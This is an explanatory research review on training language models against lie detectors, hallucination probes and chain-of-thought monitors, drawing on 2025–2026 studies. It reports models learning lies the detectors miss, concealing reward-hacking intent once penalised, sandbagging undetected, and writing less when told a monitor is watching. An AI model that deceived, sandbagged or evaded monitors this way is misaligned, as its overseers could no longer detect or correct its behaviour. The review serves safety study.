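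Suppose that an undetected lie earns a reward of 1, a detected lie earns −1 and an honest answer earns 0. If the detector's sensitivity is s, the average reward for lying is

(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−1) = 1 − 2s

Lying therefore receives a positive reward on average when the detector catches fewer than half of lies. The average reward for a lie is 0.2 when the detector catches 40% of lies and −0.6 when it catches 80%.

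Random checks would need a much larger number of careful labels to have the same effect. Cundy and Gleave consider a set of 120,000 answers, a tenth of them lies. Their procedure uses 18,000 careful labels, including those needed to train the detector, and catches 80% of the lies. Using the same number of labels on randomly chosen answers would catch only 15%, and the average reward for a lie would be 0.7.

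The formula treats all lies as equally easy to catch. Suppose three quarters of the lies in the test set are of one kind, and a detector catches all of those but only 20% of the rest. Its sensitivity on the test set is 80%. If a model learns to tell only lies from the rest, the same detector's sensitivity falls to 20%, and the model earns 0.6 per lie on average.

Whether a model finds lies that the detector misses depends on the training method. GRPO favours new answers that score above their group's average. Suppose six of eight answers are honest and the detector catches one of the two lies. The rewards average 0, and only the missed lie scores above that. Training then makes similar lies more common, even if the detector catches most lies on other prompts.

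Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. The model doesn't try out new lies during training, so it gets no feedback on whether the detector would miss them.

### The experiment

Cundy and Gleave used commercial language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 simulated conversations. In each one, an assistant has background facts, at least one of them sensitive, and a user asks about them. In one conversation, the assistant's notes show that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The dataset includes a truthful answer that describes the incident and a deceptive one that denies it. An answer counts as deceptive if the background facts contradict it, whatever the model's intentions.

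The lie detector was a linear probe on the original model's middle layer, and it was trained on 5% of the data. A formula replaced the human labellers. It ranked a missed lie above the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie above the truth 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for detected lies, but its formula gives 12%.) Most runs used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which gave deceptive answers 22% of the time before training. GPT-4o graded the trained models' answers, and its labels had matched human labels 91% of the time.

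The table shows three runs, each tested on 100 prompts. The third column follows from the formula.

| Training method | Detector's sensitivity on the dataset | Pairs in which the labels favour the lie | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, on new answers | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO, on new answers | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO, on fixed pairs | 82% | 23% | 15% |

In the second run, the labels favoured the truth in 62% of pairs, yet the model lied in 93% of its answers. Nearly all of its answers scored below the detector's threshold, so the detector, which had caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, caught almost none of the trained model's own. The average reward doesn't predict this result. Cundy and Gleave's actual rewards were 2 for a missed lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie, so lying should earn less on average than telling the truth once the detector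 catches more than a third of lies.

Across all the runs, GRPO produced mostly honest models when the detector's sensitivity was above 90%. At low sensitivities, the models lied in more than 85% of their answers. The change was abrupt, but the sensitivity at which it happened is uncertain, because different parts of the paper put it at about 60%, 70% and 75%. With DPO, lying increased gradually as sensitivity fell and stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities.

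High sensitivity also leaves the reward model fewer examples of undetected lies. The preference data contained 58,500 deceptive answers, of which the detector would miss about 25,000 at 57% sensitivity and about 2,900 at 95%. Cundy and Gleave also tried a stronger reward model, trained on exact information about which lies the detector had caught, and found that it required a more sensitive detector. GRPO needed a sensitivity above about 75% to produce honest models with the stronger reward model, compared with about 60% with the ordinary one.

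The strength of the KL penalty mattered most at intermediate detector sensitivities. At about 70% sensitivity, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in around 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. At about 90% sensitivity, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. The penalty works by keeping the model close to a fairly honest starting point, so it would do little to correct a model that already lied often.

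Cundy and Gleave attribute DPO's better results to its lack of exploration. This is plausible, but the two methods differ in other ways, and DPO usually optimises less effectively. Rafailov and colleagues found that methods like DPO can also overoptimise, so a fixed dataset lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

### Why the starting payoff can mislead

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides clearer evidence that the average reward at the start of training doesn't determine the outcome. Its experiments had no lie detector. In the main one, a model judged whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. The model received a fixed reward for claiming, without proof, that the conclusion followed. It was rewarded for saying that the conclusion didn't follow only if its supporting evidence passed a check. On problems where the conclusion didn't follow, the unproven claim was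 a bluff. If an honest answer receives a reward of 1 when it passes the check, and it passes 77% of the time, a bluff with a fixed reward above 0.77 receives more on average.

In one comparison, honest answers initially received 95% as much reward as bluffs on average. Four models received the checked reward, and four others received the same average reward for honest answers, but at random. Only the first group could increase its reward by getting better at honest answers. All four models in that group ended up honest on 68 to 85% of the problems where they could bluff, while the other four bluffed on at least 80%. When a lie detector influences the reward, training can similarly favour lying, because a model can increase its reward by getting better at escaping the detector.

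### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Larger models tend to have more accurate lie detectors, but their reward models may also learn more quickly which lies the detectors miss. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) tested the combined effect on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using a variant of GRPO. With the detector at 99% sensitivity, undetected lies fell from 34% of the smallest model's answers to 14% of the largest model's.

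This result is encouraging, but the detector explains only part of it. The larger models were already less deceptive before reinforcement learning, and in the researchers' analysis that difference mattered about as much as how strongly the reward model favoured undetected lies. The researchers ran few experiments on the largest model, and they kept the KL divergence near 0.15, which they acknowledge may be less than in very aggressive training. They also counted a lie as undetected if the detector scored it below 0.999, so the 14% probably includes some lies that the more sensitive threshold used in training would have flagged.

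The procedure worked less well when the detector's training data differed from the data used to train the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some detectors on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, and used them on DolusChat. Undetected lying stayed low, but for Alibaba's Qwen models, detectors set to catch 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. If 10% of answers were lies, such a detector would send more than 36% of all answers to the careful labellers.

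A cheaper version of the procedure rejects every flagged answer without consulting a careful labeller, so false alarms penalise honest answers. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary tests, lying increased again when the detector's sensitivity rose above 90% and false alarms became common, but Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such harm, even with false-positive rates of up to roughly 50%.

### Training directly on a probe's score

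A probe can exert more pressure if its score enters the training objective directly. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues' general description of *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026), models can learn to hide deception from a probe whose score is part of the reward, but a strong enough KL penalty or enough weight on the probe's score prevents this.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports experiments on both deception and harmful content. When the researchers updated the deception probes throughout training, Qwen3-14B's honesty score on MASK rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe design. New probes fitted after training still separated honest from dishonest examples with an AUC of at least 0.98. The improvement is large, but the test used only 100 prompts, so the ranking of the designs is uncertain. The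 researchers also chose which version of each model to report partly by its MASK score, so the results are somewhat optimistic. They describe frozen probes failing for harmful content but don't describe such a failure for honesty.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) used a probe to choose the preferred answers for DPO. The share of toxic answers from a small Gemma model fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe's AUC was still about 0.98 after training. This fits Cundy and Gleave's finding that training on fixed pairs puts less pressure on the detector. However, the result comes from a single run with 100 test prompts, and toxicity is easier to recognise from the text than deception is.

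### Measuring sensitivity again after training

These results suggest that the minimum sensitivity a detector needs depends on the training method. A detector that catches 70% of lies may be adequate for DPO, or for GRPO with a strong KL penalty, but not for GRPO with a weak one.

An error in measuring a detector's sensitivity can therefore affect whether training produces honest models. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, re-examined a lie detector whose developers had reported at least 96% sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate. After correcting a mistake in how the published code set the threshold, they got 73%. In Cundy and Gleave's GRPO experiments, models were mostly honest at 96% sensitivity, but 73% is close to the point where they switched to lying.

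A correct measurement of a detector's accuracy can become outdated even without any training against the detector. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested detectors on models instructed to lie and on 13 models they had trained to conceal something. One trained model, for example, treated the user as female but denied knowing the user's gender. For the three detectors that used activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where chance is 0.5) fell from 0.81–0.85 on instructed lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones.

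The developer therefore has to measure sensitivity on lies the trained model itself tells, which takes more labels as the model becomes more honest. If 8% of its answers are lies, 100 labelled answers contain about eight. If the detector catches four of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 16% to 84%. Finding 100 lies would take about 1,250 labelled answers, including ones the detector passes.

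Such a check can also show how to improve the detector. In the run where the model lied in 93% of its answers, many of the lies scored below the threshold but well above honest answers. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. If the developer then used that threshold to label data for another round of training, the model could adapt to it as well. Cundy and Gleave recommend checking for this with a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling.

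## Hallucination probes used as rewards

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector influenced training only through the labels, but a developer can also use a probe's score directly as the reward. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, did this to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact). They trained Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, to retract or correct its own mistakes, and report that the complete system hallucinates 58% less than the original model.

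### From checked claims to a reward

The reference measure was Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, which costs too much to run on every sample in training, so Prasad and colleagues used it to label data for four probes. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers to questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini picked out every verifiable claim, about 65 per answer, and checked each one twice. It found 65% of the 5 million claims supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided. Prasad and colleagues count the unsupported claims as hallucinations.

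Two of the probes are used to detect doubtful claims. The localisation probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and the classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination. Both use attention, as Google DeepMind's misuse probes do. When the probability reaches 0.7, the system flags the claim and uses a separate prompt to have Gemma write a short continuation that maintains, retracts or corrects it, which Prasad and colleagues call an intervention.

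The original Gemma was bad at correcting its own unsupported claims. It maintained 39% of the claims that Gemini had found unsupported, and Gemini judged only 15% of Gemma's attempted corrections successful. Retractions succeeded 69% of the time, but they are easier because they only have to identify the mistake.

The other two probes supply the reward. They learned from Gemini's grades for about 630,000 interventions, and they estimate the probability that a correction or a retraction has succeeded. Gemma also acts as a judge of form, so an unreadable intervention earns −0.2 and a vague one earns 0. Leaving aside some upper and lower limits, the remaining interventions earn

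correction: probability of success

retraction: 0.65 × (probability of success − λ)

The number λ starts at 0 and keeps the policy from relying on the easier option. After each round of training, it changes according to

new λ = old λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

The early results show why this was necessary. After 60 training steps, the policy resolved 53% of the hallucinations that the probes had correctly flagged, but nearly all of these were retractions. The share it successfully corrected had fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%. By the end of training, at step 360, the share resolved was about the same, but the share corrected had risen to 16.5%.

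Each training step used 32 attempts at each of 1,024 flagged claims, or 32,768 interventions in total, and compared attempts at the same claim with one another, as GRPO does. The localisation and classification probes determined which claims the policy worked on, but their scores were not part of the reward, so training put direct pressure only on the two reward probes.

### Accuracy in validation and in use

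On held-out data, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94. In use, the monitoring system had a precision of 0.85 and a sensitivity (called recall in the paper) of 0.56. The AUC can't be compared directly with the other two figures because it averages over all thresholds, while they describe a single threshold that Prasad and colleagues did not tune for the evaluation.

The published counts imply about 0.9 false flags per answer among roughly 50 claims that Gemini did not mark as unsupported, a false-positive rate of about 1.8%. If the scores for true and false claims followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 0.94 would catch about 54% of hallucinations at that rate. A sensitivity of 0.56 is therefore roughly what you would expect from the validation result at such a strict threshold.

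The probe's inputs also differed between validation and use. In validation, it read the original model's activations and got the boundaries of each claim from Gemini. In use, it read the trained model's activations and relied on the localisation probe for the boundaries. Comparing the same system before and after training is a fairer test of whether training damaged the monitor. Sensitivity went from 62% to 61% when the interventions were kept out of the answer, and from 62% to 56% when the system inserted them, perhaps because the mistakes that remain in a corrected answer are harder to detect.

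Low probe sensitivity limits how many hallucinations the system can resolve, because even better interventions could not fix those the probes miss. With interventions inserted, the trained model made 9.6 hallucinations per answer, and the probes missed 4.2 of them. The policy corrected 22% of the 5.4 they caught and retracted 36%, so it resolved about a third of the total.

A lower threshold would catch more hallucinations, but false flags do more harm after training. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model stood by it 29% to 44% of the time, depending on the run, while the trained model almost always retracts or "corrects" it. This is because maintaining a claim earns a reward of 0, even when the claim is true.

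With a success rate of 58%, a flag does more good than harm only if the claim has at least a 63% chance of being false, since 0.58 × 0.63 is about equal to 0.37. If the probe is well calibrated, its threshold of 0.7 is already close to that limit. (This leaves out the effect of an intervention on the rest of the answer, which turns out to be large.)

### Where the 58% comes from

The table follows the average number of hallucinations per answer, calculated from the published counts.

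| | Hallucinations per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, no interventions in the text | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, interventions in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting repaired and damaged claims | 7.4 | 13 points |

The 10 points come from the change in the policy. The reward applied only to interventions, so this improvement in its ordinary answers is a side effect of learning to correct mistakes. The 35 points come from placing interventions in the answer, because the model then continues with its own corrections in context and makes fewer false claims. The last 13 points come from the 3.1 hallucinations per answer the policy resolved, minus the 0.9 true claims it damaged.

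The 58% figure therefore describes a model that runs with four probes, interrupts itself about six times per answer, and uses best-of-32 selection. In this selection, the policy writes 32 interventions, the system takes the most common action among them, and a reward probe chooses the best example of that action. Using the trained model alone would give the 10% figure.

Much of the reduction doesn't require reinforcement learning, as a comparison of the overall reductions shows.

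| | Interventions kept out of the text | Interventions in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6% | 31% |
| Model fine-tuned on graded interventions | 10% | 39% |
| Model trained with probe rewards | 31% | 57% |

The first and last rows allow one attempt at each flagged claim. The fine-tuned model's results come from a single run. Monitoring the original model and inserting its interventions gives 31%, more than half of the final figure. Training with probe rewards adds about 25 points in both columns, and best-of-32 selection adds about one more point.

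Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards* attributes 24.9 points of the original model's reduction in hallucinations to the effect of inserted interventions on later text. Yet the original model resolved only about a fifth of the hallucinations that the probes caught. Interrupting an answer to question a claim seems to make the model more careful afterwards, even when the correction itself is poor. Interrupting at randomly chosen claims would be a useful control, because it would separate the benefit of the probes from the benefit of interrupting.

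### What the rewards cost

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the reward for the first 300 steps would have cost $344,064, based on one web search request at $0.035 for each of 32,768 interventions per step. Collecting the rewards from their own system took 12.43 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 an hour each, or about $3,818. The Gemini estimate is about 90 times higher. It includes only search fees, so it understates what Gemini would charge for the same number of rewards. But Gemini's rewards might be more accurate, in which case training could need fewer of them.

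The comparison also leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini verified 5 million claims twice, in about a million requests of ten claims each, and graded roughly 660,000 interventions. At the same search price, this would cost about $58,000. With the $3,818 added, the cost advantage for a first training run falls to between five and six times. For a developer who reused the probes in later runs, it would be closer to 90 times. In its summary, Goodfire gives the cost of training as roughly $2,500, which is less than the paper's figure for the rewards alone, and doesn't explain the difference.

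Gemma is bad at grading its own interventions, although this would remove the need for outside labels. A single attempt by the original model resolved 17% of the hallucinations that the probes caught. Choosing from 256 attempts raised this to 22% with Gemma's scores and to 34% with the reward probes' scores. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues trained a policy on Gemma's grades, and it hallucinated more. They lacked the resources to repeat that experiment with the final set-up.

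### Why the reward probes read a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma while it processed the policy's text. The copy's weights never change, so the policy can raise its score only by writing different text. If the probes had read the policy's own activations, training could also have raised the reward by shifting the policy's internal representations so that equally poor interventions scored higher.

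The frozen copy and its probes form a fixed reward model, much like the proxies that Gao and colleagues studied. Freezing the copy prevents one kind of evasion, but the policy can still overoptimise the reward by learning to write text that the probes score incorrectly.

After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model instead of the frozen copy and used them to choose the best of 32 interventions. The system resolved 55.3% of the hallucinations it had caught, compared with 55.5% when the probes ran on the frozen copy. A developer can therefore run one model after training instead of two. Goodfire concludes that changing a model's behaviour is far easier than changing its representations.

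The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Training never rewarded the model for changing its representations, so the result can't show how easily they would have changed under such a reward. The test was also fairly insensitive. A single attempt by the trained policy already resolved 52%, so the result would have fallen by only about three points even if the probes had become useless on the trained model.

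Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks whose rewards had loopholes and penalised the policy when a probe on the live model detected an exploit. In a coding task, the policy first learned to exploit the loophole in ways the probe already misjudged. Its representations shifted to evade the probe only after the cheating had become common. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model would have prevented the later shift but not the initial cheating.

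Wong and colleagues' biography task is the closest to Goodfire's. The reward rose with the number of facts, their accuracy and the quality of the writing, so the policy could earn more reward by inventing facts. A simple probe penalty did not reduce hallucination, and an improved version reduced it by only 9 percentage points. The probe had caught 68% of hallucinations in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. A language-model judge cut the hallucination rate by 86 points once they had chosen a more capable judge and a lower threshold.

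Differences other than the frozen copy could also explain why the two studies' results differed. Wong and colleagues' policy received a higher reward for inventing facts, whereas nothing in Prasad and colleagues' reward favoured false claims. The models also differed in size, and one probe was used to penalise bad answers while the other was used to reward good repairs. Wong and colleagues did find one way to use live activations without shifting the representations: dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. However, the policy still exploited errors that the probe had made from the start.

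### Side effects

The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it didn't hallucinate less simply by making fewer claims. When Gemini compared 999 pairs of answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity, it chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Training also changed the model's next-word probabilities somewhat more within unsupported claims than within supported ones, as Prasad and colleagues had hoped.

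All of these checks used the trained model without inserted interventions, the version with the 10% reduction. The 58% reduction came from answers with about 59 claims each, so the reduction in hallucinations per claim was slightly smaller, roughly 55%. A bigger reservation is that most of the successful interventions were retractions, which warn the reader about a claim without supplying the right answer.

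Inserted interventions also ruined about 3% of answers. When a user asked about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy correctly changed one detail and then wrongly added that it knew of no such case. It kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues had not trained the policy to continue from its own interventions. They expect that this training, with a better base model, would solve the problem.

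### How far the evidence goes

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the data for the probes, counted the hallucinations in the final evaluation and graded the interventions. If it makes a systematic mistake, the evaluation will probably repeat it. For example, if Gemini marks true but obscure facts as unsupported because it can't find a source, the probes learn to flag them, the policy learns to retract them, and Gemini counts every retraction as a success.

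Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples by hand, using their own web searches. A grader that searches for evidence should also be harder to mislead than the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which were given only the answer. But Prasad and colleagues don't report how often they disagreed with Gemini, so readers can't tell how much of the 58% its errors might explain. An evaluation by people or by a different model with search would be more convincing.

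The policy's success at corrections was still rising at step 360, so the run can't show whether or when a decline like the one in Gao and colleagues' experiments would begin. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might make evading the probes easier than learning the intended behaviour.

### The dispute over training on model internals

Training on interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, has a bad reputation among AI safety researchers. The post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* defends some versions of the idea but calls this reputation deserved. It quotes a 2022 warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Penalising the thoughts that a detector flags encourages better thoughts, but also bad ones that are harder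 to detect. In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique".

The objection extends beyond the accuracy of one probe because some researchers hope to use interpretability as a final, independent check on a finished model, for example to find out whether it is deceptive. If the model has already learned to satisfy the tools used in that check, a good result means little. The developer might also fail to notice the damage, because training has compromised the tools that would reveal it.

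In the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, accepts that the naive approach fails, because a model trained directly to lower a probe's score will learn to fool the probe. He proposes that developers avoid "fighting backprop". Backpropagation calculates how each weight should change to improve the training objective. If developers try to block something inside the model that the training data teach, the model finds another way to represent it. McGrath argues that they should make the behaviour they want the easiest way to improve the objective, and he presents the frozen reward probes as an early example.

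For the independent check, McGrath suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that use little enough compute to run constantly, while a test before deployment can use slower, more thorough ones. He admits that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, so they might fail together, as a monitor and its canary can.

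The research is still reasonable to do. Developers already train models on imperfect measures of behaviour, and a probe may detect uncertainty that doesn't appear in the model's text. The independent check is also not yet a working safeguard, given how poorly the detectors Cooney and colleagues tested recognised trained deception. But using a method in research is different from using it on the most capable models. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two of Goodfire's leaders, the company accepts that its techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

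Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Wehner and Fritz tested a toxicity probe that kept its signal through preference training but not through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports that selecting a robot's actions by a model's internal features produced much higher scores than random selection but did not make the robot succeed more often.

The most direct test of Goodfire's position would be to repeat Prasad and colleagues' training, but run the reward probes on the policy's own activations and train for well over 360 steps. Researchers would then examine the resulting model with tools not used to train it.

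## Chain-of-thought monitors under training pressure

The dispute over training on a model's internals closely resembles one over training on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Because this reasoning is in ordinary language, a second language model can read it for signs that the first intends to cheat or deceive. OpenAI uses such monitors in its layered system and keeps their flags out of the reward. The case for keeping the flags out starts from an experiment published in March 2025, in which penalizing suspicious reasoning taught a model to stop writing down its intentions. By September 2026, however, the reasoning of OpenAI's newest model had become less informative, apparently without any such penalty.

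### What written reasoning reveals

A monitor can often detect serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, from a model's actions alone. Actions help much less with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. If a model gets 60% on a test of dangerous abilities, its answers may look the same whether or not it could have done better. A note in its reasoning about which questions to get wrong would show that it was sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives sandbagging as an example of why a monitor needs the reasoning as well as the actions.

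A model is more likely to write such notes on difficult tasks. It can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token, so on a problem with many dependent steps it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. A complicated plan will therefore usually leave traces in the text, but a model may carry out a simple one without writing about it.

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether the models mentioned the hints they used. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers that followed a hint, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

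Reasoning that leaves out a hint can still be useful. Exame also reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test were faithful by other measures. *Learning to Be Monitored*, a 2026 paper on training models to be easier to monitor, distinguishes reasoning that faithfully explains an answer from reasoning that merely contains evidence a monitor can use.

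*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends investing in chain-of-thought monitors alongside other safety methods. It also warns that the signal these monitors rely on may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

### The 2025 penalty experiment

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) concerns models that exploit loopholes, for example by subverting the tests in a coding task instead of solving the task. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced reasoning model during training. The reasoning model often wrote out its plans openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and GPT-4o could detect them.

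The researchers then penalised the model for this kind of reasoning. Most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model learned to hide its intent, so the reasoning no longer gave the monitor the same evidence.

To see why this can happen, suppose a model's reward is 1 for passing the tests, minus 1 if its reasoning is flagged. On a hard task, honest attempts pass 20% of the time and earn 0.2 on average. A cheat that the model plans openly earns 1 − 1 = 0. The same cheat with nothing suspicious in the reasoning earns 1. Leaving the plan out of its reasoning is also easier for the model to learn than solving hard problems.

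The drop in flags would then overstate the drop in cheating. For example, if a model cheats 100 times and the monitor flags 90 of these, it misses 10. If the penalty reduces cheating to 70 times but the monitor flags only 14, it misses 56. Flags have fallen by 84%, while cheating has fallen by 30%.

OpenAI's experiment used a deliberate penalty, so it doesn't show how much weaker the training pressure would have to be to do no harm. That became a practical question in 2026.

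### Accidental grading of reasoning

OpenAI found that some of the AI graders that set rewards for its recent models had been able to read the models' chains of thought. Such a grader might lower the score of a good answer because a guess is acknowledged in the reasoning, and training would then favour reasoning without such acknowledgements. OpenAI discovered the problem by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to detect this kind of grading automatically.

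OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which assessed them in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The evidence suggested that access to the reasoning had little effect on the graders' scores or the trained models. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. OpenAI also deliberately graded reasoning in several experiments, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. All but one of those experiments graded reasoning on more samples than the training of any affected released model had.

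Redwood Research largely accepted OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. This personal estimate depends partly on trusting OpenAI's account of its unpublished evidence.

The remaining doubt is that a small effect could add up over a large training run. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts, so the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, Redwood used 1.5% as the share of training attempts affected. If the reasoning changed 1% of the scores on those attempts, the pressure would be roughly equivalent to grading 0.01 × 0.015, or 0.015%, of the training entirely on its reasoning. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guessed, that would be 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood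 thought this might be more training than in almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines. OpenAI treats the true scale as commercially sensitive.

Some kinds of reasoning may also be more sensitive to grading than those OpenAI tested. If a model mentioned a wish for power in one chain of thought in 1,000, and training removed those mentions, general tests would probably not detect the change. A monitor might still catch the model planning a harmful action, but the developer would have lost an early warning about the model's goals. Redwood estimated a chance of about 3% that the accidental grading had suppressed this sort of evidence.

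Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's alignment risk update for Claude Mythos, in which the company disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and a miscommunication caused another exposure in Opus 4.

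The damage depends on how much the reasoning changed the scores and how much training took place, as well as on the share of episodes exposed. The 8% figure therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's models were damaged more than OpenAI's. Exposing 8% of episodes to a grader that ignores the reasoning would create less pressure than exposing 1% to one that penalizes every admission of doubt.

### Measuring monitorability

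Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can work out how a model behaved from what it can see. OpenAI measures it with tests in which one model does a task, a second model answers a question about what the first did, and a separate grader supplies the reference label. The tests come in three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
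- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the behaviour had a particular property, such as cheating on a coding task.

OpenAI repeats each test with a monitor that sees only the reasoning, one that sees only actions and outputs, and a full-context monitor that sees everything. The summary score is called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as

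g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

The score is sensitivity multiplied by specificity. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and one with both rates at 90% scores 0.81. Like those two rates, the score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is in the test, so a monitor with a high score can still have poor precision when misbehaviour is rare.

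Intervention tests also can't show what the model would have answered in the same run without the hint. Suppose the model chooses option B in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 60 of 100 with one. If the hint never makes the model switch away from B, it caused 40 of those 60 answers, but we can't tell which 40. A monitor that flags 30 of the 60 could have caught anywhere from 10 to 30 of the 40, so its sensitivity to the hint's influence is between 25% and 75%. *Learning to Be Monitored* derives upper and lower bounds for tests of this type.

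The score also depends on the monitor, so a low g-mean² could mean either that the reasoning contains little evidence or that the monitor failed to detect it.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most reasoning lengths. Full-context monitoring also became less effective on average. Monitoring based on actions alone improved, but some of the gain was illusory. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra got the better monitorability score because it concealed them less skilfully.

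Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, sometimes none. A developer's existing monitor can only read what the model writes, so the reason for the brevity doesn't matter to its performance, but comparing reasoning of equal length helps find the cause. At longer lengths, the gap largely closed on three of OpenAI's tests, including one on impossible coding tasks. It remained on tests involving destructive actions and patients' opinions about their health, where Astra often gave a seemingly independent rationale for an answer that the intervention had influenced.

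OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute also tested abilities that could help a model evade monitoring.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, in chains of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem, in human working time, solved half the time without written reasoning (AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
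| Sandbagging caught by a reasoning-only monitor after instructions to evade it (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

The Institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate the 30.9-minute figure. The Institute also did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

In the sandbagging test, OpenAI told both models to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of this from either model. A monitor built specifically to detect sandbagging caught Sol nearly every time from its reasoning, so the production monitor missed evidence that was in Sol's text. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to sandbag covertly.

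In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack when the prompt did not mention monitoring. When OpenAI added only a message saying that a monitor was reading the reasoning, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A full-context monitor still caught all of them.

These were mostly artificial situations in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave. In the company's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions on its own. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. When it gave Astra secret maths problems that required written working, the monitor always detected them. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the results still show a need for auditing methods that go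 beyond the chain of thought.

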